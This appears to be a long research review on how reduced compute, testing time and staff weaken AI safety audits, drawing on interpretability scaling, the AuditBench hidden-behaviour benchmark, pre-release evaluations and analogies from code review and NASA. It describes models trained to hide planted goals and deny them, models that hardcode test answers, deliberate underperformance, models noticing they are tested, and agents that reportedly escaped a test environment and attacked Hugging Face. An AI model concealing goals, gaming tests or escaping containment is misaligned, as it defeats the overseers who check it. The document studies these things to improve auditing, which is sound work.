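The rule comes from single-word names in one layer of one model, and the training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A hidden goal has no obvious word to count, so the rule may not work as well for the things an audit looks for. The team thinks it was quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself.

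### Why the average looks smooth

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Their design, called TopK, keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Only 7 per cent of the features were dead. With $k$ at 32, the formula they fitted to GPT-4 simplifies to

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

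where $n$ is the number of features and $L$ is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The formula gives 30 per cent for 16.8 million features, 34 per cent for a tenth as many and 41 per cent for a hundredth as many, a decline with no threshold in sight.

Sudden losses of individual concepts can add up to this kind of curve, as with the ten harm categories in the earlier example. Suppose a model has a billion concepts, the $n$th most common is $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common, and a dictionary picks up the most common concepts first. A dictionary of 10 million features would cover 78 per cent of all mentions of concepts, and one of 1 million would cover 68 per cent. The smaller dictionary misses nine-tenths of the concepts in the larger one, but coverage averaged over all mentions falls by 11 percentage points. Someone who looked only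 at the average would call this graceful degradation, and they would be right for purposes that depend on common concepts.

The score that a team reports can also make the dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a common measure, which compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting the activations to zero. But with the replacement, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

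They also found that larger models need more features to reach the same error. A team that uses the same interpretability compute for each new, larger model is therefore effectively cutting its audits, just as a frozen safety training budget amounts to a cut in Canale's analysis.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The constant 0.20 in the formula would remain however large the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues included it because the curve fitted much better with it, and suggested that some of the activity may be unstructured noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that a fitted constant extrapolates the curve beyond the sizes anyone measured and does not prove that every method would hit the same floor. The review also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities, including the variation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce and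 the share of a model's traced computation that runs through the unexplained part. A figure of 30 per cent on one of these measures does not determine the figure on the other.

A team with little compute can reduce the error its dictionaries leave by training them on a narrower subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries for clinical text with GemmaScope, a general-purpose set, on the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of that error was structure a dictionary could have captured. An auditor worried about biological weapons could similarly train dictionaries on biology texts. This approach doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what the model is hiding, because they can't tell which subject to choose.

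A team that has to cut back on checking is likely to rely on a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score, the share of variation in the data that it explains. That score can look respectable even when the autoencoder has found almost none of the underlying features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a harder and more realistic version, where some features occurred more often than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude's activations. The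 artificial test shows that a score of that size is weak evidence of success, but it doesn't show that their dictionaries failed, because it used other designs.

### Less access to the model

To test audits, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and no team can repeat the test once it knows the answer.

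Other work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite suggests that access matters. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could see only models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed. In a study by Minder and colleagues (2025), a language model compared a target model's activations before and after extra training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than baselines that could only prompt the target. That comparison needs the earlier version of the target model, which a developer may not give to an outside auditor.

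AuditBench replaces the human teams with a program, so the same game can run thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 target models. In each run, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens of investigation, then submitted ten guesses. The run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

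| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of preset test conversations (a tool called Petri) | Chat | 30.9% |
| Control over how the model's text begins, used by the agent alone | Control of the input format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing varied inputs | Control of the input format | 51.6–58.0% |
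| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The third and fourth rows cover three techniques. The auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue outside any conversation. Raw text worked best, reaching 58.0 per cent overall and 86.6 per cent on the models trained on documents with the weaker method to discourage confessing.

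Access to activations helped much less than control over the input. On those same models, which were the easiest to audit, the five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained from conversations with the weaker method, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders in particular gave little benefit on any type of target.

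Anthropic reached a different conclusion in 2025, when it had its own automated auditor play the game devised by Marks and colleagues. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning, but the game had only one target. Other results in AuditBench also make it doubtful that one conclusion about activations applies to all models. On the easiest type of target, adding a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. No tool that read activations helped with a model that was unfailingly positive towards Anthropic researchers, but making the model write the user's message, with a helper, exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. Losing one kind of access may therefore do an audit almost no harm or nearly ruin it, depending on the model.

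### Better tools that did not help

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent was able to make the target continue raw text, it never did so. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper model removed this problem by generating many varied inputs at once. It also did extra work that didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens, so part of its advantage came from additional compute.

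Other tools misled the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

The remaining cause was that the agents failed to interpret the evidence they had. One target model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A larger dictionary would probably not have helped, because the agents already had the clue.

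Raw readings from the autoencoder were too long and noisy for the agents, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to add several stages of filtering and test each one. An audit needs this engineering too. A developer that grants access to activations but cuts the staff who would build the filters may get no better results with the autoencoder than the agents got without it.

### One run or many

In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single run of Anthropic's automated auditor won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Its usual weakness was settling on an early idea and no longer looking for others. Running many auditors in parallel and having another program combine their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

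If runs were independent and someone could always recognise the right answer, four runs would include a winner 43 per cent of the time, and ten would do so 75 per cent of the time. A large pool that wins 42 per cent of the time therefore does much worse than independent runs would. Runs that start from identical conditions may share the same wrong ideas, or the combining program may overlook the right one. Even so, a team limited to one run loses more than two-thirds of the pooled success rate, and the extra runs need no extra experts.

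Repeating an audit helps more for some behaviours than for others. In AuditBench, the agent with ordinary chat identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, so one run is usually enough. Opposition to AI regulation was identified in only 1 of 16 runs on one type of model. At that rate, 16 independent runs have a 64 per cent chance of finding it at least once, but they would also produce 160 guesses, which someone has to check. If the chance per run is practically zero, more runs of the same kind won't help.

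AuditBench varied the tools but kept the length of the investigation fixed, and Anthropic's comparison has only two points, so neither gives a curve of audit performance against the auditor's effort. Rerunning the AuditBench agents at 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 tokens would give one with little extra work, since Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models and the agent.

### Audits before a release

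Developers already use these methods on commercial models. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, looking for sycophancy, hidden goals and other faults. One of its agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found behaviours that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In tests on models with planted faults, the agent found 7 of the 10 faults, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

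Anthropic says that such audits take a lot of researchers' time, and that people without automated help may be unable to keep up as the number of models grows. By January 2026, its production audit paired a person with an automated agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of the models sabotaged Anthropic but had not been trained to conceal it. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

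Those are good results from a very small sample. An audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three, and one that wrongly flags 78 per cent of harmless models would have the same chance of clearing both. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, so in Kaur's terms the test is the easier kind of positive control. Treutlein and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to current Claude models that are overtly trying to sabotage the company.

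### Planted faults and natural ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody would know what an audit had missed. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Work by Minder and colleagues indicates that a short period of extra training changes a small, readable part of a model. A goal that emerged gradually over the whole of training might be spread more thinly through the model.

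AuditBench shows that the success of an audit depends on how the behaviour was planted. Across all tools, agents identified the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained from documents with the weaker method against confessing, and in 22.2 per cent on models trained from conversations with the stronger method. On the harder models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer that chose its tools by testing them on the easier models would have chosen the wrong ones for the harder models. Nobody knows whether natural faults are more like those in the easier models or the harder ones.

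The scoring is also generous. The agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if one is right, but a real auditor has no answer key and would have to test all ten. The agent would also submit ten guesses about a healthy model, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a natural fault may not be concealed at all. Audits have also found faults that nobody planted. The agent that examined Claude Opus 4 noticed the model drifting into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that these methods can detect a natural oddity, at least one conspicuous enough to appear in open conversation, but it gives no detection rate because nobody knows how many others there were. For now, failing to find planted faults is a good reason to distrust a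 reduced audit, while finding them is weaker evidence in its favor, and weakest when the model did not conceal them.

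## What is lost when testers get days instead of months, or when there are fewer of them?

Auditing games usually give every auditor the same amount of time, and red-teaming studies rarely report how many expert hours each finding took. So evidence about the effect of testing time comes mostly from what companies and testers say about particular releases, and from a few measurements in other industries.

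### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a newer and more capable model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Some got less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

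Those people also described less thorough work. Testers may need special datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning to find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning here means training the model further to bring out what it can do on the task. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

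Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated testing had made it more efficient. That is plausible for tests that a program can run and score, since many machines can do in a day what took people weeks. It is less convincing for problems that people find by following up odd results. One unnamed GPT-4 tester recalled to the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI has not published a comparison of its automated tests with that longer period of testing.

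President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but it sets no minimum. The limit is down from 90 days (R&D World, 2026), and participation is voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, so the public might never learn if government testers ran out of time on a model.

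Faster release schedules make long testing windows harder to fit in. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of a 49-day gap. At that pace, a laboratory would release three newer models before a six-month testing campaign like the one for GPT-4 ended.

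### What companies added in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. OpenAI promised more secure research environments, more alignment research and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

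OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the 20 per cent is measured against the same work without monitoring, the monitors use a sixth of the total. That is a large share, but it goes to watching models as they run and does not give anyone more days to test a model before release.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would show no cut. Any loss would be in work that crosses subjects, such as noticing that modest results in biology and hacking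 together point to a more serious risk.

Anthropic announced the largest increase on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

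KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. The article also reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice the 2025 rate. If so, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

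Outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, also points out that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The commentary accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. It is harder to tell what the six weeks achieved. The delay comes before training, so it may improve the next model without giving anyone more time to test it.

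### What evaluators could not conclude

METR tested o3 before its release in April 2025. When it published the results, it warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model, so the score was closer to a lower bound on o3's abilities than to an estimate of them. When the capability being tested is dangerous, this kind of error is unsafe because rushed testing makes the model look weaker than it is.

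Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (2026). Apollo had access to early versions shortly before release and saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Running the existing tests for longer would not have helped much, because Apollo lacked the time to build different ones.

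Late in 2026 some evaluators got longer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers
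- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

A visiting team with a few days and only chat access could assess the tests to some extent, but could say very little about the other claims, which depend on training data, internal records and the monitoring systems.

OpenAI will give the assessors some of the same resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it could not assess, which should give a better record of what evaluators miss than any now available.

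More time does not remove the limits on what evaluators can see or publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could have shared from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. At Anthropic, METR staff have "employee-like access", with exceptions that include model designs. The blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive promised in September.

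### Setup days

Some of a tester's work takes equally long whether the window is a week or a month. Testers have to get the model running on their systems, learn its habits, adapt their scaffolds and check that their scoring still works on its answers. If this takes $t_0$ days and the window lasts $T$ days, the time left for testing is

$$E = \max(0,\; T - t_0)$$

Suppose setup takes 5 days, after which a team can run and check 200 prompts a day. If the model fails on none of the prompts it is tested on, the odds that its failure rate is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent drop by the factor in the table's last column, calculated with Kaur's formula.

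| Window | Days of testing | Clean prompts | Cut in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 | 5,000 | 12-fold |
| 10 days | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6-fold |
| 4 days | 0 | 0 | none |

If a fixed $t_0 = 5$ days of the window are unavailable for testing, cutting the window from 30 days to 10 removes two-thirds of the calendar time but four-fifths of the testing time, and cutting it to 4 days leaves no time for testing. A 1% cut to a window of $T$ days reduces testing time by about $T/(T-t_0)$ percent, which is 1.2% at 30 days, 2% at 10 days and 6% at 6 days. Each lost day therefore removes a larger share of the remaining testing time as the window gets shorter.

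If the developer requires a tenfold cut in the odds before release, the team needs about 4,600 clean prompts, or 23 days of testing. With 5 days of setup, that takes 28 days, so a 27-day window would be too short. The US order's 30-day ceiling would leave two days to spare. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones, though safety work can continue. After setup, testers would have 9 of those days.

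Tests take different amounts of time to set up, so shortening the testing period rules them out one at a time. The setup times here are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Test | Setup | Testing days in a 30-day window | In 10 days | In 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark that the team has run before | 1 day | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| Expert search for harmful answers | 5 days | 25 | 5 | 0 |
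| Fine-tuning for a dangerous task | 12 days | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial of how much the model helps volunteers | 25 days | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Testers with four days can run only the familiar benchmark, though its score may be almost as precise as before. The Financial Times account fits this pattern, since the fine-tuning tests that OpenAI reportedly did not run on newer models are among the slowest to prepare. But those tests are also expensive, so the company may have skipped them to save money or staff.

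The model underestimates what very short tests can find. Testers notice things while they set up, and METR's short evaluation of o3 still gave a useful lower bound. The real curve probably bends down towards zero instead of stopping abruptly at $t_0$.

Developers can also shorten the setup. Testers can prepare their tasks on an earlier model, and automation can remove much of the routine work, which is the strongest part of OpenAI's defence. Testers can start on a checkpoint before training has finished, but the last stretch of training may change the behaviour they are testing. Evaluators who stay inside the company don't have to repeat the full setup for every release. At one release every 49 days, a visiting team that needs 5 days of setup each time would spend about 37 days a year on it. An embedded team would spend fewer, though a new model usually breaks some of the old tests.

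### When one person holds up a test

Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes someone to write the tasks, someone to run the model and someone who can tell whether the answers would work. Without someone to judge the answers, the test yields no result. If only one member of a team of ten, a virologist, can do this, and a manager cuts one post at random, the team has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole test. Averaged over many such teams, the loss looks proportional to the cut, but each team loses either the whole test or none of it, as with the ten harm categories in the earlier example.

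If a team of ten has one virologist, cutting two posts at random has a 20 per cent chance of ending a test that needs a virologist, and cutting five has a 50 per cent chance. With two virologists, the chances fall to 2 and 22 per cent. A developer that has to cut staff can do better than cutting at random by first listing the tests that depend on a single person. Such a list is more important when a central team is split by subject, as OpenAI has done, because each subject may then depend on fewer people.

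Headcounts can also hide the loss of a particular line of work. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who said they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. There is no public evidence that any tests stopped when they left, but three people are such a small share of the company's staff that one could not tell from the total headcount whether any had.

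New staff also need time to get started. The dozens of employees Anthropic moved first came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, so some will have to learn the new work, and experienced safety staff will have to teach them. If a newcomer takes four weeks to become useful, a six-week delay gets two weeks of full work from each. Most of the benefit would come after January.

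### How fast reviewers can read

Nobody has published an experiment in which similar teams tested the same AI model for different lengths of time. Software engineers have come closer by measuring how reading speed affects the number of defects a reviewer finds in code.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used records from a training course in which engineers write small programs, review their own work, and log their time and every defect. It analysed one set of 371 programs and another of 246, and controlled for the engineers' ability. Faster reviewers removed a smaller share of the defects. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half of the defects and design reviews caught nearly two-thirds. The researchers could calculate these shares because later stages, such as compiling and testing, exposed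 defects that the reviews had missed.

A larger but rougher study points the same way. SmartBear, which sells code review tools, examined 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code at Cisco. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen and colleagues, 2006) reports that when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of reviews. This is a little less striking than it looks, because a few very faulty pieces of code can raise the average and leave most reviews below it at any speed. Reviewers also weren't assigned a speed, so they may have read faster where they expected few defects.

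These results apply best to AI testing that consists of reading, such as reviewing transcripts of a model's behaviour. A team with a tenth of the time and the same number of transcripts will either skim them or leave most of them unread. Skimming is more misleading, because the team can still report that it reviewed everything. The exact speeds do not carry over, because an engineer reviewing a short program knows what it should do, whereas a tester reading a transcript may not know what kind of fault to look for, and no later stage reveals how many faults the tester missed.

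### Spacecraft built too quickly

In the 1990s NASA launched many small missions on short schedules and low budgets under a policy called "faster, better, cheaper". Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 of them. Nine of the first ten succeeded, but six of the 16 failed in all, most of them in 1999. For most of the decade, anyone judging by results would have concluded that the savings did no harm.

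David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes, asked whether the failures had anything in common. In *A Complexity-Based Risk Assessment of Low-Cost Planetary Missions* (2003), he scored each spacecraft's complexity from technical features such as mass, power and choice of technology, then compared the scores with development time and cost. More complex spacecraft generally took longer and cost more. Failed and impaired missions tended to have had little time or money for their complexity. A schedule long enough for a simple spacecraft could therefore be too short for a complex one.

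NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, and an independent review led by Thomas Young concluded in 2000 that the project behind them was underfunded by at least 30 per cent. One of the spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost because one program supplied thruster data in imperial units to another that expected metric units. A routine comparison of the two would have caught the mistake, but the project had too few people to make such checks.

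Bearden's result may be relevant to AI because testing windows have shrunk while models have become more capable. If the time needed grows with capability, a window that was long enough for one model may be too short for the next, even if nobody cuts it. The study is weaker evidence of where the danger begins, because it covers few missions and Bearden devised the score already knowing which ones had failed. Projects in a hurry may also have had worse management, which could cause failures on its own. His schedules included building the spacecraft as well as testing it, so they do not isolate the effect of testing time.

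Spacecraft failures are also much easier to count than AI failures. A lander that stops transmitting has clearly failed, but a model with a hidden fault may work well for months before the fault does any harm. Drawing Bearden's plot for AI would require the number of testing days for each model and a list of the releases that later went wrong, and companies do not routinely publish either.

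## How can a real cliff be told from a smooth decline?

A research team can look for a cliff by repeating a small AI model's safety training at several budgets and plotting the protection each time. But the way the team scores protection can make a smooth decline look like a cliff, and averaging the results or using a weak test can hide a real one.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a method's full budget is 64 units of compute and a fixed attack succeeds against the untreated model 90 per cent of the time. The team measures protection as the number of percentage points by which the method lowers that rate. It decides in advance to call a drop a cliff if halving the budget removes more than half of the protection and at least 20 points. Without the 20-point minimum, a fall in protection from 4 points to 1 would count as a cliff.

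The team then trains at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Equal steps of ten units would put most runs near the full budget, where very different curves look alike. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defends logarithmic axes for plots of ability against model size because developers enlarge models by multiples. Similarly, budgets are usually cut by fractions. Halving also keeps the experiment small, since the five smaller runs together use 62 units, less than one run at the full budget.

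Each budget needs its own training run. Many recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a 64-unit run measured at 16 units would not have reached that stage. It would seem to give less protection than a run planned for 16 units.

At each budget, the team trains five models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. It tests every model with the same full-strength attack, including those trained on 2 units. If the attack is weakened as the budget falls, a collapse can go unnoticed, as it did with the image classifiers that kept high scores against weak attacks.

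### Retuned settings and settings left alone

"Everything else fixed" can mean that the team retunes the settings at each budget or keeps the settings chosen for the full budget. The table shows the average protection over five seeds in both cases, with the elasticity between each budget and the next larger one.

| Budget | Retuned: protection | Elasticity | Left alone: protection | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
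| 64 | 80 | – | 80 | – |
| 32 | 76 | 0.07 | 75 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 71 | 0.10 | 66 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 65 | 0.13 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 58 | 0.16 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.21 | 2 | 1.0 |

For neighbouring budgets $B_1$ and $B_2$ with protection $P_1$ and $P_2$, the elasticity is

$$E = \frac{\ln(P_1/P_2)}{\ln(B_1/B_2)}$$

With the settings unchanged, the cut from 16 to 8 units has an elasticity of 2.2 and reduces protection by 52 points, so it meets the team's definition of a cliff. The cut from 4 to 2 units has an elasticity of 1.0 but reduces protection by only 2 points, because there is hardly any left to lose. The team should therefore report the loss in points beside the elasticity.

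The retuned column shows what the method can do at each budget. The column with unchanged settings shows what happens when a hurried team carelessly cuts the budget without retuning. The developer in the preference-data example did this by still choosing the best of 1,400 answers after losing most of the comparison data. The scaling curve that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted to the best image classifiers is closer to the retuned column.

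Retuning also takes compute. If the team tries four settings at 8 units each, it uses 32 units to find the best way to use 8. A developer with only 8 units could not have done that, so the team should either count the search in the budget or report it separately. It should also choose the settings on different prompts from those in the final test, because otherwise the chosen setting's score will be partly due to luck.

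Differences between neighbouring elasticities are easy to over-read. If each average in the table has a random error of about 5 per cent, the elasticity between two neighbours has a standard error of about 0.10, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.21 in the retuned column could be chance. A line fitted through all six points is more precise. Canale gives a formula for the 95 per cent margin on the slope of such a line when $m$ points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over $R$ factors of ten:

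$$\frac{t\,\sigma}{R\ln 10}\sqrt{\frac{12(m-1)}{m(m+1)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scatter of the logarithms around the line and $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $m-2$ degrees of freedom. With a scatter of 5 per cent, the retuned column has an overall elasticity of $0.13 \pm 0.05$.

### Testing the fitted curves on new budgets

The team fits three curves to the averages for the unchanged settings. The smooth curve is a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. The S-shaped curve is $P = P_{\max}/(1+(B_0/B)^h)$, where $B$ is the budget, $B_0$ is the budget that gives half of $P_{\max}$, and $h$ sets the steepness. The segmented curve has one straight line above a break and another below it. The break lies somewhere between 8 and 16 units, but the data can't locate it more precisely.

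A curve with more parameters tends to fit the data it was fitted to more closely, so the team compares the three candidate curves on new budgets. It picks budgets halfway between the old ones on the logarithmic scale, where the curves differ or where the drop occurred.

| New budget | Straight line | S-shaped | Segmented | Protection in five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6 | 59 | 75 | 70 | 69, 70, 71, 72, 73 |
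| 11.3 | 40 | 41 | 63 or 16 | 2, 3, 64, 65, 66 |

At 22.6 units, the straight line is 12 points off the average, the S-shaped curve 4 and the segmented curve 1. At 11.3 units, the average protection is 40, which matches the straight line and the S-shaped curve. But no individual model is near 40, because three kept almost all of their protection and two lost almost all of it.

The runs at 8 units had shown the same pattern, with four models scoring between 1 and 3 and one scoring 62, for an average of 14. The share of models that keep their protection falls from five in five at 16 units to three in five at 11.3, one in five at 8 and none at 4. The chance of keeping the protection declines fairly smoothly, even though each model either has it or lacks it. A developer normally trains one final model, so at 11.3 units it faces something like a 40 per cent chance of a collapse, which the average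 score of 40 points does not show.

This pattern also occurs in real experiments. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small language models on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the results split into a successful group and a failing one. As the models grew, the most common result jumped suddenly, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. On a related counting task with the same data and settings, one random seed produced a sudden jump and another produced a nearly straight line.

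Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change. No model succeeded below a minimum size, but some succeeded once they reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Most runs still failed at that size, so a team that trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Their experiment with a pretrained model is nearer to a budget cut, because it varied the amount of relevant training data. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most models scored near zero because they could not produce an answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, the models split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Above 20 per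 cent, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. A 1.5-billion-weight model reached that level with a smaller share of questions. The training had nothing to do with safety, and replacing the last layers only imitates training from scratch, so the result is a reason to look for two groups in safety experiments but not evidence that they will appear.

Five seeds may be too few to reveal a collapse. If a method collapses in 20 per cent of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five runs will succeed. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 14 runs, or 29 if the true rate is 10 per cent. The team can run the extra seeds at the budgets where the curve begins to bend.

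### When the measure creates the cliff

The best-known warning about false jumps comes from research on model size. Wei et al. (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that large language models have and small ones lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" starts with a model whose error on each token shrinks smoothly as the model grows. If $p$ is the chance of getting one token right, and an answer scores only when all $L$ tokens are right, then the score is about $p^L$. A similar calculation applies to an agent that must get through a 20-step task without one unsafe action, so its success rate can fall steeply even if its safety at each step declines smoothly.

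| Reliability at each step | Chance of a safe run over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

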